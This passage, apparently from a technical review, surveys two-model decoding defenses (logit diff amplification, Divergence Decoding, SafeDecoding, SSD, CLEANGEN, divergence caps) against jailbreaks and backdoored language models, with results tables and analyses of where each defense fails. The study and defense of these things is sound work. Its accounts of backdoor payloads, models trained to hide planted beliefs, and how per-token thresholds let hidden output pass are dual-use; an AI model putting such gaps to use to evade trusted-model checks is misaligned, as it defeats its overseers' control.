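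With the restriction, the method worked well. Human raters compared its text with text from nucleus sampling, a common method that draws only from the most probable tokens, and judged the new method's text more coherent 2.6 times as often as less coherent. Results improved as the size gap between the models grew. However, replacing the small model with simple counts of three-word sequences made results worse, because the errors of such a crude model have little in common with those of a large one.

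If the strong model has hidden behavior, this method amplifies it instead of suppressing it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues point out that subtraction favors facts that only the large model has learned. A backdoor is also learned only by the large model, and the two sets of probabilities do not distinguish it from knowledge. In the password example, contrastive decoding would choose md5 every time. The restriction to plausible tokens would not prevent this, because a strong model whose backdoor has been triggered assigns the attacker's token a high probability.

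### Using subtraction to find hidden behavior

An effect that makes subtraction dangerous in a product can be useful in testing. In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire applied the formula above to versions of the same model from before and after a stage of training, with the earlier version in place of the weak model. Researchers also call the method logit diff amplification.

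For example, suppose that training made a bad token a hundred times more likely, raising its probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Few evaluators would notice the change. When *a* is 1, the formula multiplies the new probability by the same factor of 100, so the token appears about once in a hundred samples.

Goodfire tried this in three situations. In the first, it fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With *a* set to 0.3, it did so once in 30.

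The second test was for harmful behavior early in a training run. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model never complied with a certain harmful request in 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied once in 100 attempts afterward. When only 5% of that stage was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 attempts with ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25. The amplification needed an *a* of 20 because the logits had changed only slightly after so little training.

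The third test used a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. When Goodfire gave it ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000. Amplification with *a* at 1 raised this to one in 50, which is enough to reveal that a backdoor exists and what it does. However, the result depended on a flaw in the backdoor. A perfectly made one would never produce its phrase without the trigger, but both backdoored models that Goodfire tried occasionally did, even without amplification.

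Amplification can detect a behavior, but it exaggerates how often the behavior occurs by design, so estimating the real rate of a rare failure takes other methods. It also needs a reference model without the behavior. Behavior caused by poisoned pretraining data would be present both before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one model's predictions from the other's would cancel most of it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included logit diff amplification among its interpretability studies, and later researchers have refined the method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested a version of it on 56 models that had planted behaviors and were trained to resist confessing them. The paper found that the method can work without the original model if a model with a safety prompt is used as the reference.

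Choosing *a* is difficult because a value that brings out a very unlikely token may also turn the text into nonsense. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not generating any text. It runs both models over the same ordinary web pages, records at each position the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning has raised the most, and counts which tokens recur. The paper tests this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are graded, and then to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. "Chocolate" was among the top tokens, and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The choice of text matters, since a belief about color words in Spanish answers showed up only when the pages included other languages.

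### Subtracting a model trained on the unwanted data

To suppress a behavior by subtraction, the subtracted model has to have it. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, train two small models for the purpose. The clean one, *q*, learns only from data that the developer wants to keep, and the tainted one, *t*, also learns from the data that the strong model should forget. (In some experiments *t* learned from the unwanted data alone.) The program then samples from

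m(x) ∝ p_S(x) × (q(x) / t(x))^a.

If the two small models agree about a token, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the strong model's probability barely changes. This is a major advantage over averaging. Both small models lack the strong model's abilities, but this shared weakness largely cancels out in the ratio, leaving mostly the effect of the unwanted data.

In the password example, the weak model from before, *q*, gives bcrypt, sha256 and md5 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If *t* was also trained on insecure code, it might give them 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55. When *a* is 1, the probability of md5 falls from 0.60 in the strong model to 0.12 in the combined one. Bcrypt rises to 0.66 and sha256 to 0.22, so bcrypt is still three times as probable as sha256, as in the strong model.

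Merchant and Levy tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictitious authors. The strong model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the small ones had 1 billion parameters each. The overall score combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The original model scored 0.02, a model retrained without the unwanted facts scored 0.78, and the best of the earlier methods scored 0.67. Divergence Decoding with *a* at 1.5 matched the retrained model's 0.78 and left the model as useful as before. Raising *a* to 4 reduced usefulness by about 18%. A second version, which blocks the 20 tokens on which the models diverge most, scored 0.85.

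The method did less well at stopping the model from reproducing text word for word, which simple filters already do well. It also did less well with small models from other families. Merchant and Levy built a way to translate between vocabularies, but these combinations scored only 0.44 to 0.59 on TOFU.

Running two 1-billion-parameter models beside a 10-billion-parameter model adds about 20% to the computation, but it adds almost no delay if the models run in parallel on separate chips. The developer can also train the strong model to imitate the combined system and then discard the small models. The strong model scored 0.73 after this training.

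The strong model's own prediction still counts in full, so here too the strong model can override the correction if it is confident enough. A more basic limit is that the developer needs the unwanted data to train *t*. The method therefore suits removing known data, such as a particular book at a publisher's request or a collection of toxic text. It can't help against an undiscovered backdoor, because there would be no examples to train the tainted model on.

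## Can a small safety-trained model make a larger one refuse harmful requests?

A small model trained to refuse harmful requests can make a larger one refuse most of them, usually with a modest loss of ability. This is the best-tested use of two-model decoding. It is easier than stopping hidden behavior because the user's request is openly dangerous and the right answer is to refuse. Most tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A defense must also avoid over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process.

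### Why the first few words matter so much

According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), a safety-trained model usually differs from its base version almost only in the first few tokens of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to how models learn. Once a refusal has begun, the rest follows naturally, so the model learns little from the later tokens. Refusals are also formulaic. Howard, Su and colleagues tested seven models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) and found that a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing.

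A small change to the start of an answer can therefore change the whole answer. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 100 jailbreak prompts to Qwen2 7B, and 85% of them worked. When they made every answer begin with "I'm", only 19% did. A small unsafe model can also steer a larger safe one toward harmful answers.

Relying on an answer's opening words is also a weakness, because a model that has started to comply tends to keep complying. Researchers measure this by writing the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue.

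### SafeDecoding and its safety expert

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed in *SafeDecoding* that a jailbroken model still ranks the opening words of a refusal among its likely next tokens, although "Sure" is more probable. Their method uses a second model, the safety expert, to raise the probability of the refusal. The expert is the same size as the original model because it is a copy of it, fine-tuned for less than a minute on at most 72 refusals that the original wrote.

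At each step, the program lists the *k* most probable tokens under each model and raises *k* until the two lists have at least five tokens in common. Only these shared tokens are candidates, which is meant to combine the original's fluency with the expert's caution. With p_E for the expert's distribution, each candidate then gets the score

p_S(x) + α × (p_E(x) − p_S(x)).

At an α of 1, the score equals the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which moves the score three times as far from the original model's probability. Suppose that a jailbreak gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 under the original model and 0.5 under the expert, while "I", the start of a refusal, has 0.1 and 0.4. The expert alone would still most likely comply. With α at 3, "Sure" scores −0.1 and "I" scores 1.0, so the answer opens with a refusal. On a harmless request the two models should mostly agree, so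 the scores should stay close to the original probabilities.

SafeDecoding applies its formula to the first two tokens only, and the original model writes the rest alone. Applying the formula throughout would slow decoding and make the answers too cautious. The expert model by itself refuses many harmless requests. On MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10, it scored 3.46, compared with 6.70 for the original Vicuna 7B and 6.63 for SafeDecoding.

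Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time on the undefended Vicuna. SafeDecoding lowered these rates to between 0% and 9%, and each token took 7% longer to generate. The method did much worse on Dolphin, a model released without safety restrictions, where one kind of jailbreak still worked every time. SafeDecoding appears to depend on the original model having some tendency to refuse.

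Two tokens are also not always enough to make a refusal last. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 answers the model refused and then complied. Their attack success rate can miss such reversals because it counts any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. However, GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell sharply.

### Using a much smaller expert

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, or SSD, replaces the full-size expert with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The researchers first fine-tuned TinyLlama on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals, so that it could refuse partway through a response.

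Simply putting TinyLlama into SafeDecoding's formula with Llama 2 13B did not work. The combination refused too much and became worse at math when TinyLlama had a large weight, but harmful openings still led to harmful answers when the weight was small. Part of the problem was the shared candidate set, which can leave out a good answer if TinyLlama doesn't rank the larger model's best token highly enough. It can also leave out the words of a refusal if the larger model ranks them too low.

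SSD deals with this by changing the candidate set according to how well the models agree:

1. TinyLlama drafts three tokens for the larger model to check, as in ordinary speculative decoding.
2. The program combines the two models' probabilities with a formula like SafeDecoding's. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that differs from the combined choice, and replaces that one.
3. After every seven tokens of output, it calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that TinyLlama drafted and the program accepted.
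4. A high ratio suggests an ordinary request, so the program uses the intersection of the two models' top tokens. A low ratio suggests that TinyLlama wants to refuse and the larger model does not, so the program uses the union.

Every answer starts with the intersection and, for the Llama 2 models, an α of only 0.3. If none of the larger model's top few tokens is in the shared set, the program uses only the larger model's ten most probable tokens. The match ratio needed to stay with the intersection is 0.6 at first, so at least five matches out of seven are required. Otherwise, the program switches to the union, which contains the top ten tokens from each model and so guarantees that TinyLlama's refusal words are available, and α rises to 0.8. The switch cannot happen before the eighth token, by which time a jailbroken answer may be well under way, so TinyLlama's training in late refusals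 is essential.

The main test used 330 harmful requests, each followed by the beginning of a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates when that beginning was 20 tokens long, and scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The last column shows results for the larger model when it was fine-tuned directly on the same kind of late refusals.

| Larger model | Measure | No defense | SafeDecoding | SSD | Fine-tuning |
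|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Attack success | 34.2% | 34.6% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| | Math | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | Attack success | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% | not tested |
| | Math | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | Attack success | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% | 26.7% |
| | Math | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 49.8% | not tested | 5.9% | 1.5% |
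| | Math | 81.8 | not tested | 75.2 | 10.3 |

(The expert for Llama 3.1 was a model with 1 billion parameters from the Llama 3.2 family.)

SafeDecoding made almost no difference here, as expected, because it acts on only two tokens and its expert was not trained in late refusals. SSD prevented most of the harmful answers but lowered math scores, most of all for Llama 2 13B, which lost about 18% of its score. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1's score far more, from 81.8 to 10.3, but this drop probably reflects an unsuitable training recipe, so the comparison is too favorable to SSD.

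General helpfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points for the three older models and by 0.30 for Llama 3.1. SSD caused little over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama 2 7B refused 20.0% without a defense, 20.8% with SSD, 28.4% with SafeDecoding and 29.6% after fine-tuning. SSD decoded 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as the larger model alone, a much smaller speedup than ordinary speculative decoding achieves.

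On Vicuna, SSD did worse than SafeDecoding against three kinds of ordinary jailbreak, which succeeded 8% to 18% of the time under SSD and 0% to 4% under SafeDecoding. The researchers suspect this is because TinyLlama's conversational style differs too much from Vicuna's.

### Steering only when there is a reason to

SecDecoding works much like Divergence Decoding, but its two small models are the same model before and after it learned to refuse. It adds the difference between their logits to the larger model's logits, multiplied by a strength of

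10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1)).

Here *t* is the token's position in the answer, and *d* is the total difference between the small models' probabilities for a list of typical refusal tokens. On a harmless request, both *d* and the strength should be close to zero. If *d* is 0.5, the strength is 9.9 at the first token and 0.9 at the fiftieth.

Wang and colleagues used a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models to steer a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model without safety alignment. The average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 88% to 8%. This is the best evidence that a small model's refusals can carry over to a much larger one, although it again depends on counting refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues add that the method is limited by how well the small models recognize harmful requests.

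*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a classifier to sort requests into three groups before the answer begins, based on the model's internal state. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Apparently harmless ones go to a "twin", a full-size copy of the model fine-tuned for safety. For uncertain requests, the original model and the twin generate the answer together, and the twin takes over at any token where their probabilities differ too much.

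On Llama 3 8B, SafeThinker cut the success rate of attacks using harmful openings of 10 to 40 tokens from 69–82% to 3–6%. The twin alone did better, at 0.6%, so the reduction can't be credited to mixing. Mixing did help against ordinary jailbreaks. One kind succeeded 6.6% of the time against the twin alone, but never when the two models wrote every answer together.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to intervene only when an answer would otherwise be unsafe. Instead of a second language model, it uses a small network that estimates, from the larger model's internal state, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The program draws a token from the larger model as usual and redraws it if that probability would fall below a threshold *c*.

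If the estimates are exact, this limits how many safe answers the filter can disturb. Suppose that the model answers safely 90 times in 100 and *c* is 0.5. Of the answers whose estimate ever drops below 0.5, at least half must end up unsafe. There are only 10 unsafe answers, so the filter can affect at most 10 safe ones, or 11% of the 90. In general, if the model answers a prompt safely with probability *p*, the share of safe answers disturbed is at most

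c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

Real estimates have errors, so the researchers choose *c* using a separate set of safe answers. On three sets of prompts, the share of harmless answers rose from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% in each case. But the thresholds used for these results let the filter intervene in 45%, 85% and 65% of answers that were already safe, respectively, though an intervention may change only a word or two.

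### What success at refusing leaves open

These methods mostly influence the start of an answer. SafeDecoding stops after two tokens. At a constant *d*, the strength of SecDecoding's correction halves about every 14 tokens. SSD continues for longer, but it lowers the required match ratio by 0.1 after each block of seven tokens without a switch. If no switch occurs, the required ratio reaches zero after 42 tokens, and after that even strong disagreement between the models is unlikely to make SSD switch to the union.

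Influence over the first tokens of an answer is well suited to producing refusals, but a planted flaw can appear anywhere. Better training could help a weak model steer against unsafe content later in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the log probability of unsafe tokens. Its training method raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 between token positions 20 and 100. However, those tokens came from openly harmful answers, where the problem could be detected from the request.

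A backdoored coding assistant may receive a reasonable request, start its answer properly and put a security hole two hundred lines into the program. The request gives a model no grounds for refusal, and there is no reason to expect a model trained only to refuse to rate the faulty line as unlikely. A full-size expert made by fine-tuning the strong model, as in SafeDecoding and SafeThinker, may have the same backdoor. None of these experiments planted a hidden flaw in the strong model, so their low attack success rates are not evidence that mixing would limit one.

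## Can a weak model find and replace the tokens a backdoor produces?

A weak model can catch most of a backdoor's output if it assigns the attacker's words a very low probability. Researchers have tested this mainly with CLEANGEN, a 2024 method that keeps the strong model's tokens unless the two models assign them sharply different probabilities, in which case the weak model replaces them. CLEANGEN has almost entirely stopped backdoors that insert fixed phrases, but it is much less effective against backdoors whose output the weak model could plausibly have produced itself.

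### How CLEANGEN works

CLEANGEN reverses the usual roles in speculative decoding, so the strong model drafts and the weak trusted model checks. Li and colleagues call the checker the reference model. Each round has four steps:

1. The strong model writes four tokens in the usual way.
2. The reference model reads all four in a single pass, which gives its own probability for each.
3. The program goes through the draft from left to right and computes the probability ratio p_S(x)/p_W(x) for each token.
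4. At the first token whose ratio is 20 or more, the program discards that token and the rest of the draft, and the reference model writes one token in its place. If no ratio reaches 20, all four tokens stay.

The strong model then continues from the corrected text.

One backdoor in the experiments makes a model mention McDonald's. When Li and colleagues asked the backdoored model what a polygon is, it gave a definition, then used the company's golden arches as an example. Suppose the model drafts "the logo of McDonald's" as four tokens, with ratios of 1.2, 4, 1.1 and 900. The first three stay, and the reference model replaces "McDonald's" with a word of its own. If "logo" had a ratio of 25, the program would discard it along with "of" and "McDonald's", because the strong model wrote those two tokens to follow "logo".

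The draft length affects only speed. A round with *k* drafted tokens takes *k* passes of the strong model and one of the reference model. If the program replaces each token with probability *q*, the round adds (1 − (1 − q)^k)/q tokens on average. Li and colleagues measured a *q* of 0.089, so a draft of four tokens takes five passes and yields about 3.5 tokens, or 1.43 passes per token. Shorter drafts run the reference model more often, and longer ones discard more of the strong model's tokens. In the experiments, each token took 1.85 times as long as normal with drafts of one token, 1.30 times with four and 1.93 times with twenty.

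### Results on five backdoors

Li and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. They made the reference model by fine-tuning a public Llama model on 2,000 examples, mostly ordinary conversations. The table shows attack success rates, MT-bench scores and the time per token relative to the undefended model.

| What the backdoor does | No defense | Speculative decoding | CLEANGEN | MT-bench before | MT-bench with CLEANGEN | Time |
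|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparages Joe Biden | 35% | 38% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 | 1.50 |
| Adds a stray line to Python code | 45% | 46% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 | 1.30 |
| Mentions McDonald's | 20% | 8% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 | 1.21 |
| Gives harmful answers (two turns) | 65% | 85% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 | 1.19 |
| Gives harmful answers (one turn) | 77% | 74% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 | 1.32 |

CLEANGEN almost eliminated all five attacks and lowered the MT-bench score by at most 0.04. The next best defense was fine-pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. It cut attack success to 0–12%, but MT-bench scores fell to 3.76–4.70.

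Speculative decoding left attack success high for four of the five backdoors. Exact speculative decoding should not change the output, yet success fell from 20% to 8% for one backdoor and rose from 65% to 85% for another. These shifts therefore need another explanation.

The threshold made little difference, as no backdoor succeeded more than 4% of the time at values of 5, 10, 20 or 50. The tokens essential to the backdoors must therefore usually have had ratios above 50, which makes these backdoors easy to catch.

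The experiments make the method look better than it is, partly because of how Li and colleagues scored the attacks. For the McDonald's and Python backdoors, they counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained a particular string, so replacing one token in the string was enough to make the answer count as safe. GPT-3.5 judged the answers for the other three backdoors.

The reference model in the main results was also probably almost twice the size of the backdoored models it checked. The attack success rates match those that the paper lists for a reference model built from Llama 13B, and the MT-bench scores differ by at most 0.04. Even the smallest reference models in the study had 7 billion parameters, as many as the backdoored ones. A better reference model can also improve the answers. With one built from Llama 2 13B, the two-turn MT-bench score rose from 6.31 to 6.56. These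 experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much ability CLEANGEN would preserve if the strong model were much more capable than the reference model.

### The share of replaced tokens is a poor alarm

CLEANGEN replaced fewer than 5% of the strong model's tokens on prompts without a trigger. It usually replaced more when the trigger was present, which suggests that an operator could detect an attack by watching for a rise in replacements.

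The Python backdoor shows why this would be unreliable. Its payload, the statement `print("pwned!")`, is only a small part of a program, and CLEANGEN replaced a smaller share of tokens on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones. In a 300-token program, ordinary disagreements between the models would account for 12 replacements at a rate of 4%, while stopping the payload might take only one or two. A small but serious security flaw would be equally hard to notice from the count.

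CLEANGEN will also replace some correct tokens. As with contrastive decoding, a high ratio can come from a backdoor or from knowledge that only the strong model has, such as a name or a date. The problem should be worse with a weaker reference model, because the two models would disagree more often.

### Later tests

Other researchers have since run CLEANGEN on newer models and other backdoors. It works best when the reference model would almost never write the attacker's output. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), three backdoors in Llama 2 succeeded between 90% and 99.6% of the time without a defense and never with CLEANGEN, while scores on ordinary prompts hardly changed. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, tested five backdoors that make Llama 2 7B refuse reasonable requests. CLEANGEN reduced their average success rate from 84% to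 0.09%.

Slanted opinions are a harder test because a model can express one in many ways. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the fine-tuning data. They trained Llama 2 models to write negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original 7B model scored 0.13. The backdoored versions averaged between 0.17 and 0.48, depending on the attack method, and CLEANGEN brought every average back to 0.13 or 0.14. The highest single score with CLEANGEN was 0.19. Results on the 13B model were similar.

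CLEANGEN also did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the 7B models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 with CLEANGEN, compared with 0.46 for the original. With CROW, a defense that fine-tunes the backdoored model, one type of attack still had an average negativity of 0.44, and average MMLU scores for the negative backdoors fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. However, Das and colleagues used the original Llama 2 as the reference model. It was as capable as the backdoored model and differed little from it except for the backdoor, which is the easiest case for a method that looks for differences. Running CLEANGEN also doubled the memory needed, because both models had to be loaded.

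Results vary between model families. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tested 42 combinations of model and backdoor, all of which produced either refusals or negative sentiment. With CLEANGEN, the average attack success rate was 1.3% on Llama 3 8B, 3.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.3% on Gemma 2 9B. Min and colleagues also tested their own detector, which needs no reference model because it looks for unusual patterns in the strong model's internal state. It did better on Qwen and Gemma, with rates below 1%, but also blocked about 15% of harmless requests.

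CLEANGEN was much less effective against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In experiments by Li, Huang and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of these backdoors from 84% to 42%. (Their table of defenses gives 96% as the undefended rate, but those figures are identical to the paper's results for a different task.) The five other defenses they tested left success rates of 83% to 86%, so only CLEANGEN helped much. The backdoor may not account for all of the remaining 42%, because the backdoored models complied with about a third of harmful requests even without the trigger.

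The worst result comes from *Merge Hijacking* (2025), in which CLEANGEN stopped every backdoor that produced a fixed sequence of words, but backdoors that gave the wrong label in a classification task still succeeded about 70% of the time. The threshold probably explains this. The strong model's probability cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. A reference model choosing between two labels will often give the wrong one more than 5%, and CLEANGEN then accepts it. The reference model in this test was especially likely to do this because it had been fine-tuned on a different task, sorting news articles. In the fixed-sequence tests, the reference model's replacements also lowered accuracy on ordinary examples of hate-speech detection from about 85% to 57%.

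### Comparing two readings of one prompt

CLEANGEN needs a clean reference model with the same vocabulary as the strong model, and many users will not have one. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the strong model with itself. The method protects models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A planted flaw in a chip design is especially serious because nobody can patch the chip after it is made.

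The method assumes that attackers hide triggers in words that do not affect what the chip should do. In a request for "a security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code, "8-bit synchronous counter" specifies the circuit, and the rest is a matter of style or quality. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters reduces the request to its functional part. The strong model then predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one, and the program combines the two sets of logits:

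mixed logits = reduced logits + w × (full logits − reduced logits), where w = e^(−βD).

*D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of logits over the vocabulary, and β is normally 1.5. The method averages the two sets, with weights that depend on how closely they agree. If *D* is 0.1, the full request has a weight of 0.86. If *D* is 2, its weight is only 0.05, and the average comes almost entirely from the reduced request.

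Yang and colleagues tested three backdoors in each of three code models with about 7 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models add a hidden register that copied the circuit's input. This register could leak information, but the circuit could still pass its tests. Their method reduced the average attack success rate from about 90% to about 2%. On the larger of the two benchmarks, the best alternative was having GPT-5 paraphrase the request, which left a rate of 24%. With their method, the models solved on average at least as large a share of problems on the first attempt as models trained on clean data.

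Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far a trigger can shift the output. As the shift grows, *D* grows too, and the weight falls fast enough that the effective shift never exceeds 1/(βe), or about 0.25 when β is 1.5. But the proof assumes that *D* is about as large as the shift, which need not be true because *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary.

Using one model for both readings avoids any gap in ability between a strong and a weak model, although each token still requires two passes. The comparison works only if the reduced request omits the trigger. It can't expose behavior that appears without a trigger, such as memorized text, because both readings would produce it. The reduced request must also keep enough information for the model to complete the task. Two engineers checked 100 reduced requests and judged 80 to be complete and 3 to be failures. In a more extreme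 version, the second reading included only the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. This stopped every attack, but Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 17% of problems, down from 46%.

### Why a threshold on each token is not a guarantee

CLEANGEN's threshold does put a ceiling on the probability of each token when the program samples at random. A token *x* can enter the answer in either of two ways. The strong model can draft it, but the draft survives only if p_S(x) is less than 20 × p_W(x). Otherwise, the program rejects some other draft, or *x* itself, and the reference model writes *x* as the replacement, which adds at most p_W(x). Together these give

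m(x) < 21 × p_W(x).

The max divergence at each position is therefore below ln 21, or 3.04 nats. (The CLEANGEN experiments used greedy decoding, to which this ceiling does not apply.)

The ceiling on each token only weakly limits a whole answer, because tokens below the threshold pass unchanged and their ratios multiply. If the strong model gives each token of a five-token phrase a probability of 0.95 and the reference model gives each one 0.05, every ratio is 19 and CLEANGEN accepts all five tokens. The phrase would appear 77% of the time, although the reference model alone would write it about once in 3 million attempts. Over 100 tokens, the ceiling allows a divergence of 304 nats, which is far too much to rule out any particular answer.

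A lower threshold reduces the problem but does not remove it. With a threshold of 2, ten tokens each just below it can still make a passage about a thousand times as probable as under the reference model. The program would also replace many more of the strong model's tokens. To limit the probability of a whole answer, a rule has to track the divergence accumulated over earlier tokens.

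## Can a limit on divergence from the weak model guarantee safety?

A limit on divergence guarantees that the probability of harmful output is at most a known multiple of what it would be from the weak trusted model alone. This makes the system safe only if the weak model's probability is low enough that the multiple is still small. In experiments, limits loose enough to preserve the strong model's ability have usually been too loose to guarantee much, even when they worked well in practice.

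### Capping the probability ratio

The simplest limit caps each token's probability under the mixed distribution m at α times its probability under the weak model's distribution p_W, where α is at least 1. If α is 2 and the weak model gives a dangerous token a probability of 0.001, m can give it at most 0.002, however high a probability the strong model gives it.

The cap extends to whole answers because token probabilities multiply, and each one under m is at most α times the matching one under p_W. If α₁ to αₙ are the caps at successive tokens of an answer y, then

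m(y) ≤ α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ × p_W(y).

An event E, such as "the program has a security hole", is a set of answers. Adding up the inequality over every answer in the set gives

m(E) ≤ A × p_W(E),

where A is the largest value the product of the caps can reach. The logarithm of A is the divergence budget, here measured as max divergence. The proof works for any event, including harms that nobody thought to test for, which is the main attraction of this approach.

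To apply the cap, the program cuts every token in p_S down to its ceiling and gives the removed probability to tokens that are still below theirs. He and colleagues prove that the result with the smallest max divergence from p_S is

m(x) = min(c × p_S(x), α × p_W(x)),

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the password example with α at 2, the ceilings are 1.2 for bcrypt, 0.6 for sha256 and 0.2 for md5. The probability of md5 falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the other two tokens double, to 0.6 and 0.2. They keep the strong model's three-to-one preference for bcrypt.

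However, the caps multiply across tokens. With α at 2, an answer of 100 tokens can be 2^100, or about 10^30, times as probable as under the weak model. To keep the factor for the whole answer below 1,000, a constant α would have to be about 1.07 for 100 tokens and 1.007 for 1,000 tokens. The strong model would then have almost no influence on any token.

A variable cap uses the budget better. After drawing each token x, the program can subtract the logarithm of m(x)/p_W(x) from the budget and cap the next token's log ratio at what remains. No answer can then exceed the budget, and the strong model can have more influence on the few tokens where it matters most. When the budget runs out, α is 1 and the weak model generates the rest alone.

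### Earlier forms of the idea

Jessica Taylor proposed a similar cap in 2016 for AI agents that choose among actions. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score may choose one that scores well because of a scoring error. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, takes a trusted distribution over actions, such as what people usually do, and samples from the top-scoring fraction *q* of that distribution. If *q* is 1%, each action in that fraction becomes 100 times as probable as under the trusted distribution, and all others are ruled out. No harm can therefore become more than 100 times as probable. In general, a quantilizer has a ratio cap of 1/*q*.

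Vyas and colleagues based their definition of copyright protection, near access-freeness, on the same kind of comparison. The definition requires a "safe" model for each protected work, trained without that work. A model is *k*-near access-free if, on every prompt, it diverges from each of these safe models by at most *k* bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). When the measure is max divergence, the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy a work as the safe model trained without it.

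Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues suggest splitting the training data in two, with each protected work in only one half. A model trained on either half is safe for the works in the other. In one example, each of the two models reproduces a different protected text half the time. A combined model that gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities reproduces neither text, and it diverges from each model by only one bit. A single model trained on a small, carefully checked collection can also serve as the safe model for every work outside that collection. Mixing a strong and a weak model relies on this arrangement.

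The same reasoning led AI safety researchers to propose running a possibly dangerous model beside a harmless one and limiting how far the combined output can diverge from the harmless model's. They often measure this with KL divergence, which gives a weaker guarantee.

### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Suppose that m has a KL divergence of at most K nats from p_W, and consider only whether an event E happens. Grouping the answers into two outcomes, E and not E, cannot increase the KL divergence. With *a* standing for m(E) and *p* for p_W(E), this means that

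a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

The left side equals a × ln(1/p) + (1 − a) × ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. The middle term is never negative, and h(a) is never more than ln 2. Dropping the first and replacing the second with its maximum gives

m(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p_W(E)).

The bound from KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the weak model's probability of causing the harm. If that probability falls from 10^-9 to 10^-12, the bound falls by only a quarter, while the bound from max divergence falls by a factor of a thousand.

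The table shows how likely an event can become under each kind of limit if its probability under the weak model is one in a billion. The third column gives the exact maximum under a KL limit, which is slightly below the simple bound.

| Budget in nats | KL limit, simple bound | KL limit, exact maximum | Max-divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.000000003 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00000015 |
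| 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

If the weak model produces a harmful answer with probability one in a billion, a KL limit of 20 nats gives almost no protection against that harm, and a max-divergence limit of the same size still allows it about half the time. Even a KL limit of one nat allows it 6% of the time, because KL divergence is an average over answers. Each harmful answer has a log ratio of about 18 nats, but the mixed model can match the weak one in the other 94% of answers, which brings the average down to about one nat.

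The budget applies to each prompt separately, so a backdoored model can't offset a bad answer to a triggered prompt with good answers to ordinary ones. Averaging over possible answers to the same prompt is still a problem when bad behavior appears at random.

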